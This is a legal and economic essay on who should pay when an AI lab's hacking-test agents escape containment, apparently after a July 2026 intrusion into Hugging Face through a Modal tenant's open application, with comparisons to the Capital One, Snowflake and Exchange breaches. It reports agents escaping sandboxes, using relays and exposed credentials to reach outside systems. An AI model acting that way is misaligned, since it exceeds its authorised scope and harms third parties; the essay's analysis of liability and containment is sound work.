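Ramakrishnan mainly argues that courts can hold labs accountable without strict liability. Negligence law already covers accidents during internal tests, which product liability law may not. It also lets courts consider an activity's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Much of his case against strict liability concerns customers who misuse a model, or adapt it badly, after its release. That has little bearing on what happened in July, when OpenAI was running its own agents. His point about benefits to others does apply, because hacking tests can help defenders everywhere.

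Weil replies that the negligence standard fails where AI is most dangerous. According to Ramakrishnan, he argues that if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's behaviour, a court cannot name the precaution that the lab should have taken. Even if the court can name one, the victim must show that it would have prevented the harm, which is hard with a system that nobody fully understands.

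Ramakrishnan answers that running a model at all can be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. He cites the English judge Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there. He also notes that courts often relax the requirements for proving causation when the defendant was clearly careless. He would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself, for example when an agent does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Breaking into Hugging Face would probably qualify, and Hugging Face could then get its case to a jury without first obtaining OpenAI's internal records.

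But that reform would not solve every problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating. Tort law currently offers that owner no remedy, and Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to create a new duty to provide one. Much of Hugging Face's loss may have been of this kind, and traditional strict liability would not cover it either.

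Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the lab owns. Suppose a lab worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer option. Negligence gives it a reason to take care, because doing so might let it avoid liability altogether.

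Weil's proposals include a partial answer. He would require labs to carry more liability insurance as their models become potentially more dangerous, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February. An insurer that had to pay part of the loss could charge more for the riskier release. No insurer could cover $5 trillion, so he would add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for uninsurable risks. These measures aren't needed for an incident the size of July's, which OpenAI could pay for.

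A legislature does not have to choose one rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes across-the-board strict liability, and Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) proposes different rules for different uses and harms. A narrow statute could make a lab strictly liable when it turns off a model's filters to test how well the model can attack computers and the agent breaks into an outsider's system. The statute would also have to cover investigation and repair costs, and apply equally when a released model breaks into an outsider's system on its own.

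Under Ramakrishnan's approach, a lab that had taken every reasonable precaution could win in court, and the company its agent attacked would bear the cost, whereas the narrow statute would make the lab pay. When neither company has been careless, it seems fairer to charge the one that decided to run the test and expected to benefit from it.

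## How three cloud breach investigations divided the blame

Regulators, judges and investigators have already divided blame between cloud providers and their customers, though never in a case involving an AI lab. The attackers who breached Capital One in 2019 and Snowflake's customers in 2024 used weaknesses in what the cloud customers controlled. Microsoft's email service was breached in 2023 through a weakness on Microsoft's side.

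### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in storage that it rented from AWS. It also used AWS to run a web application firewall, a program that filters requests before they reach a website. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found she could make this firewall send requests for her, a technique called server-side request forgery. Any machine on AWS could get temporary login credentials from the instance metadata service, an internal address that answered every request from the machine itself. Thompson used the firewall to request the credentials and send them back to her.

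The credentials belonged to an access role, a set of permissions that Capital One had given the firewall. The role could read credit card applications, which a firewall has little reason to do. The D&O Diary's *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing the criminal complaint, reports that Thompson used the role to list more than 700 storage folders and buckets and to extract data from them. Capital One had encrypted the data, but as the plaintiffs in a suit described in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* pointed out, AWS automatically decrypted files for any role with permission to read them.

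The theft affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the complaint in *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, Thompson took about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. Capital One didn't find out until July, when a stranger emailed the bank about a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Thompson had built a tool that scanned AWS for customers with misconfigured accounts, and prosecutors said she used it to take data from more than 30 organisations. One person working alone could therefore find dozens of vulnerable customers.

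#### The regulator's case against the bank

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, fined Capital One $80 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) calls this the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach. The Federal Reserve ordered the bank's parent company to improve its risk management but did not fine it, according to regreport.info's *Capital One hit with $80 million civil money penalty* (2020).

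In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC said little about the firewall and traced the problem to about 2015, when Capital One failed to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud. The bank had not designed some of its network controls well, and it lacked adequate protection against data leaving its systems. Its internal auditors missed many weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

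The OCC also criticised how Capital One dealt with security alerts, so it expected the bank, as the cloud tenant, to detect a theft as well as prevent one. When it announced the penalty, the OCC (2020) wrote that it had "positively considered" the bank's efforts to notify customers and repair the damage.

The OCC's findings do not mention Amazon, but this is weak evidence that Amazon did nothing wrong. The OCC was deciding whether a bank it supervised had managed its own risks, and it did not compare the bank's conduct with Amazon's.

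#### The claims against Amazon

The people whose data Thompson took sued Amazon and GitHub as well as Capital One. AWSInsider (2019) reported that one early suit alleged Amazon knew about the weakness and "did nothing to fix it", and that another accused GitHub of failing to monitor its site for hacked data. More than 60 suits followed. When the courts combined them, the main complaint named Capital One and Amazon but not GitHub.

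The bank and its cloud provider asked a federal judge in Virginia to dismiss the case. They argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no harm the law recognises, that the companies had not caused any, and that Virginia law imposes no duty of care to protect personal information. In September 2020 the judge rejected most of these arguments. According to Mealey's (2020), he let claims for negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed at least in part against both companies.

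Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) opened by reporting that Amazon "can't avoid liability". This overstates the ruling, which only let the plaintiffs try to prove their case. Still, the judge let them try even though they had no direct dealings with AWS over this data.

The question of duty remained unresolved. Capital One asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, not economic loss. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020) reported that Amazon joined the request. The judge refused but later referred the duty question to Virginia's supreme court, which declined to answer it.

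In 2021 Amazon asked for judgment in its favour without a trial. The plaintiffs replied that Amazon should have made sure its networks were secure and should have known about the threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). By then their lawyers had reviewed more than 350,000 documents and questioned dozens of witnesses. The judge heard a full day of argument in September, but the parties agreed to settle in December, before he ruled.

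The *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2022) approved a $190 million fund for about 98 million Americans. That is less than $2 a person before legal fees, although people with documented losses could claim up to $25,000. Capital One also promised to improve its security practices. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022) lists only Capital One and two of its banks as settling defendants. No court decided whether Amazon had been careless.

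Capital One had also spent more than $100 million on cleaning up, according to ORX, which tracks losses at financial firms. With the fine and the settlement, the breach cost the bank at least $370 million before any insurance payouts.

#### The metadata service

Stephen Schmidt, then head of security at AWS, defended Amazon in an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, arguing that Capital One had configured the firewall badly and given it overly broad permissions. He also wrote that Amazon would start scanning for customers' firewalls that might have similar mistakes. This was close to what supporters of the provider view want, although Amazon offered the scans as help and did not accept a duty to provide them.

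In October 2019, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by failing to protect its customers from this technique. Security researchers had warned about the technique for years. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services already rejected simple forged requests by requiring a special header, an extra line of information that a tricked server usually cannot add. The FTC has not announced any case against Amazon over the breach.

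Amazon released a second version of its metadata service less than a month after the senators' letter. In the new version, a program must first get a temporary token, using a type of request that an attacker can rarely forge through a firewall, and then include the token each time it requests credentials. If Capital One's firewall had used this version, Thompson's trick probably would have failed despite the misconfiguration.

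But customers had to switch the old version off themselves, and those least likely to know about the danger were also the least likely to do so. Amazon did not disable the old version by default on newly released types of machine until mid-2024, more than five years after the breach.

Schmidt was right that Capital One had made both mistakes, but Amazon had designed the service that let someone who controlled a badly configured firewall get a working login, and only Amazon could change that design. Modal is in a similar position because it allows outgoing traffic by default.

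### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake runs a service that companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. In the spring of 2024, criminals logged into its customers' accounts with real usernames and passwords, downloaded the data and demanded money to keep it private.

Snowflake brought in Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. In *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024), Mandiant reported that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. Mandiant traced every case it had worked on to stolen customer logins and found no evidence that the criminals had got them by breaking into Snowflake's own systems.

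Most of the logins came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Some of these computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor might work for several Snowflake customers, so one infected laptop could expose all of them.

Mandiant identified three failures common to the successful break-ins. The accounts did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so a password was enough to get in. Some companies had not changed passwords that criminals had stolen years before, in one case in November 2020. The companies also had not restricted logins to trusted network addresses.

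All three were the customer's job under the shared-responsibility model, but Snowflake had made the first harder than necessary. Users could enrol in its second factor, but administrators had no simple setting to require it for everyone until Snowflake added one in July 2024. Before then, a company could send its staff through a separate login system that required a second factor, but many did not do this. The criminals even got into a demonstration account that had belonged to a former Snowflake employee, which also lacked a second factor. Snowflake said the account held no sensitive data.

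#### Lawsuits against both sides

Mandiant's findings don't support describing these thefts as breaches of the Snowflake platform, but court papers and news reports often do, and that description has influenced how people sued. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups related federal cases, considered two competing proposals in its *Transfer Order*. One would have gathered the suits over AT&T's data in Georgia, and the other would have combined suits against Snowflake and all of its affected customers in Montana.

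The panel chose the broader grouping in October 2024. All the plaintiffs had used the cloud providers' own "shared responsibility" model as grounds to sue, alleging that Snowflake operates under it and is therefore jointly responsible with its customers. For that reason, the panel expected Snowflake's security practices to be particularly important, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's page about the case, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

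Snowflake has had little success getting the suits dismissed. In October 2025 the Montana judge ruled that consumers had shown enough harm to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reported the consumers' argument that the thefts would not have happened if Snowflake's customers had used a second login factor. That alone would suggest the customers were at fault. To win against Snowflake, the consumers need to show that it should have required the second factor instead of only offering it.

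The same week, the judge let parents and students from the Los Angeles school district pursue negligence claims against Snowflake and largely refused to dismiss a case brought by financial institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Claims under consumer or privacy laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts also survived, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). Two of Snowflake's customers, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, must also defend themselves. Grande's *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (2025) reports that the judge refused several requests to end the claims or move them to private arbitration. As in the Capital One case, these rulings let the plaintiffs continue without deciding who had been careless.

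#### Who has paid so far

The publicly known settlement money has come from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). Two months after approving those settlements, the judge permanently dismissed the same plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake, at the joint request of Snowflake and the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) records this for the Advance Auto group. There is no public sign that Snowflake paid anything to end the claims.

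AT&T's settlement is larger, but most of it doesn't concern Snowflake. A Texas judge gave final approval to the $177 million deal on 2 October 2026. Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026) reports that $149 million is for an unrelated breach. The remaining $28 million is for the theft from AT&T's Snowflake cloud workspace, which involved call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. Most people who claim for that theft should get about $7. AT&T denied wrongdoing.

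Snowflake and Ticketmaster had not settled as of April 2026, according to National Case Alert, a site run by lawyers who represent plaintiffs. In July the Montana judge fined Ticketmaster $5,000 for how it had handled the plaintiffs' requests and ordered it to hand over material about its internal investigation and security spending, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. The material could show how much Ticketmaster knew about its weak logins, and so help divide responsibility between the two companies.

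Snowflake's shareholders have also sued the company. In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed in May, they allege that Snowflake concealed how poorly customers' data was protected and that its share price fell further when the thefts came to light. The complaint also covers falling demand and insider share sales, so the size of any payment would not measure how much investors lost because of weak logins.

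Snowflake changed its rules much faster than Amazon had. In October 2024 it made a second login factor mandatory by default for people using passwords in new accounts. Two months later it announced a plan to end password-only logins for existing accounts, including forgotten ones that the default for new accounts didn't cover. Amazon had announced no such plan for its old metadata service.

### Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023

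Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the person is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers check the signature before letting the person in. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a token for someone else's account without knowing the password.

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to read email at 22 organisations. They got into the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

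The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private security experts that studied major incidents, to investigate. The board could not compel companies to cooperate, but Microsoft did. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board concluded that the break-in was "preventable and should never have occurred" and blamed Microsoft.

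The board found that Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. In 2021 Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a major outage, and it had not built a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw in how Microsoft's systems checked tokens let it work on government email. The board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and it called for an overhaul of Microsoft's security culture.

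Microsoft's customers could have done almost nothing to keep the hackers out. A long password and a second factor don't stop someone who can forge proof that a user has already logged in. Capital One could have given its firewall fewer permissions, but the State Department had no setting that would have fixed the problem with Microsoft's key.

The State Department was still the first to notice. It had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that customers on cheaper Microsoft plans did not get. After the breach, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Tenants on Modal's Starter plan have a similar problem because their logs are kept only briefly.

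Microsoft also moved its signing keys to better-protected hardware, automated their replacement and started a company-wide security programme. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. No US regulator is known to have fined the company over the intrusion, and it faced no litigation comparable to the Capital One or Snowflake cases.

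The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving a mistaken explanation uncorrected. In September 2023 Microsoft published its theory that the hackers got the key from a file saved after a software crash. It later realised it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft still does not know how the hackers obtained the key. This is a reason for some caution about Modal's statement that its isolation held in July 2026, which Hugging Face and OpenAI accept but cannot check from inside the platform.

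In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. Most public information about the July 2026 incident has come instead from the companies involved and from a brief investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and colleagues.

### Fines, lawsuits and new defaults

| | Capital One, 2019 | Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Exchange Online, 2023 |
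|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Misconfigured firewall with a role that could read too much | Stolen passwords and no second factor | Stolen signing key and a flaw in checking tokens |
| Who controlled it | The customer, though Amazon designed the metadata service | The customers, though Snowflake made the second factor optional | Microsoft |
| Who was fined | Capital One, $80 million | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |
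| Who was sued | Capital One and Amazon; GitHub at first | Snowflake and its customers | No comparable litigation |
| Who has paid settlements | Capital One, $190 million | AT&T, $28 million; Advance Auto Parts, $10 million; Neiman Marcus, $3.5 million | Nobody, as far as is known |
| What the provider changed | A safer metadata service, optional in 2019 and a default for new machine types from 2024 | A mandatory second factor, first for new accounts | Better-protected keys and more logs at no extra charge |

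The investigators' findings mostly match the tenant view. The OCC and Mandiant traced the thefts to customers' configuration mistakes, while the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the provider for a flaw that no customer could see or repair. By that reasoning, Modal's customer would get most of the blame for its open application, but if an agent had broken through the platform's isolation, most of the blame would fall on Modal.

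The penalties match fault much less closely. Investigators blamed Microsoft most clearly, but no regulator is known to have fined it. Capital One paid $80 million, partly because banks have a regulator that can punish poor security. A customer like the one on Modal probably has no such regulator, unless it is a bank or a hospital.

Providers were more exposed in court. In both sets of consumer cases, judges let negligence claims against the provider go forward, even though investigators had traced the thefts to customers' mistakes. A provider can therefore face years of litigation over a customer's misconfiguration. But customers have paid all the publicly known settlements with the people affected, and no court has yet ruled after a trial on whether Amazon or Snowflake was at fault.

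Tenants can't always be relied on to pay for a breach. Capital One and AT&T are among the largest companies in the United States, and each could afford its settlement. If the two-person firm with a forgotten demonstration had been in Capital One's place, the 98 million people would have recovered almost nothing from it, and their lawyers would have had much more reason to press the case against Amazon.

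All three providers made their services safer after the breaches, including the two that had blamed their customers. This supports the provider view on prevention, because Amazon and Snowflake could protect thousands of customers who had made the same mistakes but whose data had not yet been stolen. The changes don't prove that either company had been negligent. A company may improve its product after an accident because it has learned something, and American courts generally don't allow such improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

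But the providers could have acted sooner. Other cloud companies already had a safer metadata service and better key management, and second login factors were common long before 2024. The providers made their defaults safer only after a very public loss, when reporters, senators or investigators were asking questions. Modal announced no change to its open default for outgoing traffic in its account of the July incident.

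Three breaches are a small sample, and these became famous partly because they affected so many people. Investigators might treat a minor break-in at an obscure customer differently, or never look at it.

### Why an AI lab is different from a thief

In each of these breaches, the intruder was a criminal or a state. A Seattle jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to time served and five years of probation. An appeals court rejected that sentence as too lenient in 2025. As an individual engineer, Thompson could never have repaid $190 million to the people whose data she took.

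The Snowflake thieves were not much better placed to pay. Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and admitted stealing records of more than 100 million AT&T customers (Krebs, 2026, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*). The next month, a former US soldier was sentenced to 70 months in prison for his part in the thefts and extortion (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*). The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms (KIRO 7, 2026, *'Hiding behind a screen'*), and AT&T's settlement for the same theft is about 11 times that amount. American victims of the hackers who used Microsoft's key have little prospect of collecting damages from the Chinese government.

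So the victims sued the tenant and the provider because those were the only parties who could pay. We can learn something from this about how to divide responsibility between those two, but very little about what share they should bear when the intruder is an agent run by OpenAI, which is easy to identify and can pay for an incident of this size. A lab that cited Capital One to argue that tenants pay for their own misconfigurations would be leaving out the intruder, the party whose position the lab is in.

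The difference also affects prevention, because a regulator can require a lab to contain its agents before they reach anyone's server but could not have required anything similar of Thompson or a Chinese intelligence service.

Another difference may help Modal and its customer. Capital One and AT&T lost information that people had entrusted to them, and the Virginia judge allowed the negligence claim against Capital One because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the bank took on a duty to protect that information. Hugging Face had entrusted nothing to Modal's customer. It was a stranger attacked from that customer's server, and none of these cases decided what a tenant or its provider owes such a stranger.

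If Thompson had been running a hacking test for a large software company, told to break into whatever she was given, and had got into Capital One's files by mistake, the plaintiffs would surely have sued her employer too, and would probably have listed it first among the defendants.

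## Which party can prevent the harm at the least cost

Capital One could have given its firewall fewer permissions, and Amazon could have redesigned its metadata service. Either change would probably have stopped Thompson. When more than one party could have prevented a loss, a common economic test puts the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970.

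The test assigns the duty by the cost of prevention, regardless of who behaved worst. If a lab could prevent an attack for $250,000 and a provider would have to spend $1 million to prevent the same attack, giving the duty to the provider would waste $750,000, even if the provider was more careless.

### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held the *Anna C* and several other barges to a Manhattan pier. The barges broke loose, a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was there to notice the leak.

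In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner is liable for omitting the precaution if B < PL. For example, if leaving a barge unattended carries a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $100, and the owner should hire an attendant who costs $50. Most precautions only reduce the risk, so economists compare B with the reduction in expected loss.

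Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking, a third from each of the two companies responsible for the tug. He also thought the owner should have expected that others might do their work badly in a busy wartime harbour. By the same reasoning, a lab should expect a few applications on the internet to be open.

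The formula can require a party to act even when someone else could have prevented the harm for less. It also requires a court to estimate P, L and B for technology it may not understand. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed instead that the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison, should pay for the accident, whether or not the precaution had been worth taking. In July OpenAI was best placed to do this, because it knew its agents had already escaped and could find out what a second barrier would cost.

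### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A platform has n = 5,000 tenants, and each has a probability q = 0.001 of running an application that an escaped agent could take over. The agent needs only one of them as a relay. If the tenants' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one application is open is:

1 − (1 − q)^n = 1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of losing control of an agent that searches for a relay, and an agent with a relay does $10 million of damage to a target. The expected loss is about $993,000 a year.

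A tenant can pay $100 a year for a settings check that finds and closes nine in ten openings. The provider can adopt a safer default that cuts q to 0.0001, at a cost of $300,000 a year, including the trouble it causes customers. The lab can spend $250,000 a year on a barrier that stops 99 percent of escapes.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance that a relay is open | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
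|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 99.3% | $993,000 | $993,000 |
| One tenant checks | $100 | 99.3% | $6 less | $94 more |
| All tenants check | $500,000 | 39.3% | $393,000 | $893,000 |
| Provider changes the default | $300,000 | 39.3% | $393,000 | $693,000 |
| Lab adds the barrier | $250,000 | 99.3% | $10,000 | $260,000 |
| Provider and lab both act | $550,000 | 39.3% | $4,000 | $554,000 |

One tenant's check is a poor way to protect strangers, because the platform has about five open applications at any time and an agent that can't use one will almost certainly find another. But if a tenant already knows its application is open, the Hand formula justifies closing it. Closing it prevents the attack if no other application is open, and that small chance is worth about $6,700 a year, far more than the cost of an hour spent setting up a password.

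The provider's default is also worth its cost, because it removes about $600,000 of expected loss for $300,000. But the lab's barrier costs less and results in the lowest total cost, so the lab is the least-cost avoider. Once the barrier is in place, the default removes only another $6,000 of expected loss and is no longer worth $300,000.

The lab would stop being the least-cost avoider if its barrier cost more than about $684,000 a year. The barrier would also cost more than it saved if the chance of an escape were below about 2.5 percent a year. OpenAI could hardly have assumed such low odds in July, after the earlier escapes.

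The difference between relays and labs doesn't depend on the invented costs. One open application can replace another as a relay, but an escape starts at a particular lab, and that lab's barrier prevents it no matter what other labs do.

A single provider, like a single tenant, can do little to protect strangers by acting alone. If an agent can choose among ten such platforms with about 50 open applications in total, one provider's new default reduces that number to about 45. The default protects strangers only if most providers adopt it, which is a good argument for an industry standard or a regulation.

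### What the example leaves out

The table counts only the target's losses, but a break-in also hurts the tenant. If a break-in has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would do $150,000 of damage to the tenant, a $100 check that removes nine-tenths of that risk is worth $135 to the tenant. A company with customer records might well have that much to lose, though the owner of a forgotten demonstration probably doesn't.

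Agents can also attack without a relay on a compute platform. In July they sent requests to outside addresses through Artifactory and used logins that people had left exposed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If an agent that finds no relay still reaches its target half the time, the provider's default would remove only about $300,000 of expected loss, roughly what it costs. The lab's barrier would keep its full value because it stops the agent before the agent chooses a route.

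The barrier might stop fewer escapes than expected, though, if its layers share a flaw. Two layers that each stop 90 percent of escapes would together stop 99 percent only if they failed independently. If half the agents that got through the first layer could use the same flaw to get through the second, the barrier would stop only 95 percent of escapes, and the remaining expected loss would rise from $10,000 to about $50,000.

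Tenants' mistakes may not be independent either, since many tenants may copy the same sample code. For the same average q, the platform would then be more likely to have no open applications at all, but one flawed sample could leave hundreds open.

The most important omission is human attackers. A lab's containment of its own agents does not stop a criminal who uses the same open application. Suppose ten criminals a year look for a relay on the platform, and each does $100,000 of damage if they find one. They add $993,000 of expected loss. The provider's default removes about $600,000 of this, and the lab's barrier removes none. It is then cheapest for both the lab and the provider to act.

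### Why several parties may owe full care

The search for a single least-cost avoider relies on the assumption that each party could prevent the accident alone, with one fixed amount of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) states this assumption in a footnote. If it holds, paying two parties to prevent the same accident is wasteful. But if each party's care removes only part of the risk, the best result usually requires some care from all of them.

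One party's precaution can make another's more valuable. The pumps on the two tugs were useless to the *Anna C* without somebody aboard to notice the leak, and an attendant could have done little about the leak without a tug nearby. Similarly, a provider's night staff can suspend a relay within minutes only if a target notices the attack and complains.

In the example, a safer default from the provider makes the tenant's own care matter more. Under the old default, closing one open application was worth about $6,700 a year, because others were probably open too. Under the safer default, that application is more likely than not the only one open, and closing it is worth about $607,000 if the lab has no barrier. A tenant that overrides a safe default therefore puts strangers at much greater risk than one that is careless on a platform where many others are careless too. Modal already kept its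 sandboxes closed to incoming requests by default, so this greater risk counts against its customer.

How the law divides a loss affects whether each party takes care. Suppose a rule made the provider pay 30 percent of any loss, however careful it had been. When the lab already has its barrier, the default prevents about $606,000 of loss a year, nearly all of it from criminals. But the provider would save only $182,000 of that, so it would not spend $300,000 on the default. According to Shavell, a negligence rule solves this problem. If everyone else has taken proper care, a party that was careless is liable for the whole loss, and one that also took care pays nothing, so each has a reason to take proper care. This requires a court to set the right standard for each party, which is hard when one party's proper care depends on what the others do.

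### How often to run the test

In Shavell's basic model, an injurer spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A strictly liable lab pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, the lab chooses the same level, because meeting the court's standard costs less than taking less care and risking liability for h.

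As Porcaro argued, strict liability spares courts from working out the right level of care. It also gives a lab a reason to improve even the parts of its care that courts cannot observe. A court can count the layers around a sandbox, for example, but may struggle to judge how attentively the staff on call read an alert.

The choice of rule also affects how often the lab runs the test, which is the main point of Shavell's earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a hacking test earns a lab $15,000 after its costs and leaves $20,000 of expected harm to strangers even when the lab takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful lab doesn't pay for that harm, so it runs the test, and society is $5,000 worse off on average. Under strict liability, the lab would have to pay for the harm, so it would skip the test.

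This argument assumes that the lab receives all the benefits of the test. If the results also help other companies fix $30,000 worth of weaknesses, the test is worth running, but strict liability would discourage it. A government could address this by paying for tests that benefit everyone. The argument for strict liability is stronger when a lab repeats a risky test mainly to improve its own product.

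### Parties too poor to pay

Liability encourages care only as far as a party has something to lose, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. The two-person firm could cause a $10 million loss, but it can't lose more than the $40,000 it has in the bank. In the example, an open application has about a 2 percent chance each year of being the one that an escaped agent uses. That is an expected cost of about $200,000 a year for a large company that would have to pay the full loss, but only about $800 for the firm.

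The firm still has a reason to spend $100 on a password, but liability would not give it enough reason to spend $5,000 on overnight monitoring. A negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a party that takes care can avoid paying damages, as Ramakrishnan argued about labs. But Shavell shows that even this incentive becomes too weak once a party's assets are far below the harm it could do, as the firm's are.

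One remedy Shavell considers is to require firms to hold minimum assets, but this would keep many small developers off the platform even if their applications did much more good than harm. Another is to require insurance, which a firm has little reason to buy voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses the firm could never pay. Required insurance works best when the insurer can see how careful the customer is, as under Google's arrangement with Munich Re and Allianz.

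The law could also make a richer party pay for harm caused by a poorer one it partly controls, as when a large contractor is liable for its small subcontractor's accidents. A compute provider has some control because it sets its own defaults and can suspend a tenant, but it knows much less about a tenant's program than a contractor knows about a subcontractor's work on its building site. Making the provider pay for all the harm its tenants cause could lead it to turn away small customers or inspect their code.

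Even a rich lab may pay too little if victims can't trace the attack to it. If they identify the lab in only one case out of four, and it then pays for the actual harm, on average it pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. Shavell proposes multiplying damages by four. This could encourage labs to hide escapes unless, as Ramakrishnan suggests, only labs that fail to disclose an escape pay the extra damages.

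### How stronger agents change the odds

A more capable agent raises P because it is more likely to escape, and it can also use applications that a weaker agent would miss. In the example, q is the chance that an agent can take over a given application, so it depends on the agent's skill as well as the owner's care. If better agents raised q from 0.001 to 0.005, the provider's tenfold improvement would lower it only to 0.0005. The chance of finding an open relay would then be about 92 percent, compared with 39 percent for the weaker agents after the same improvement. The default would remove only $82,000 of expected loss from the lab's agents, much less than its $300,000 cost.

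The UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the best evidence that agents' skills are growing quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a much better-secured network in which the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

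*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two models with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July intrusion.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

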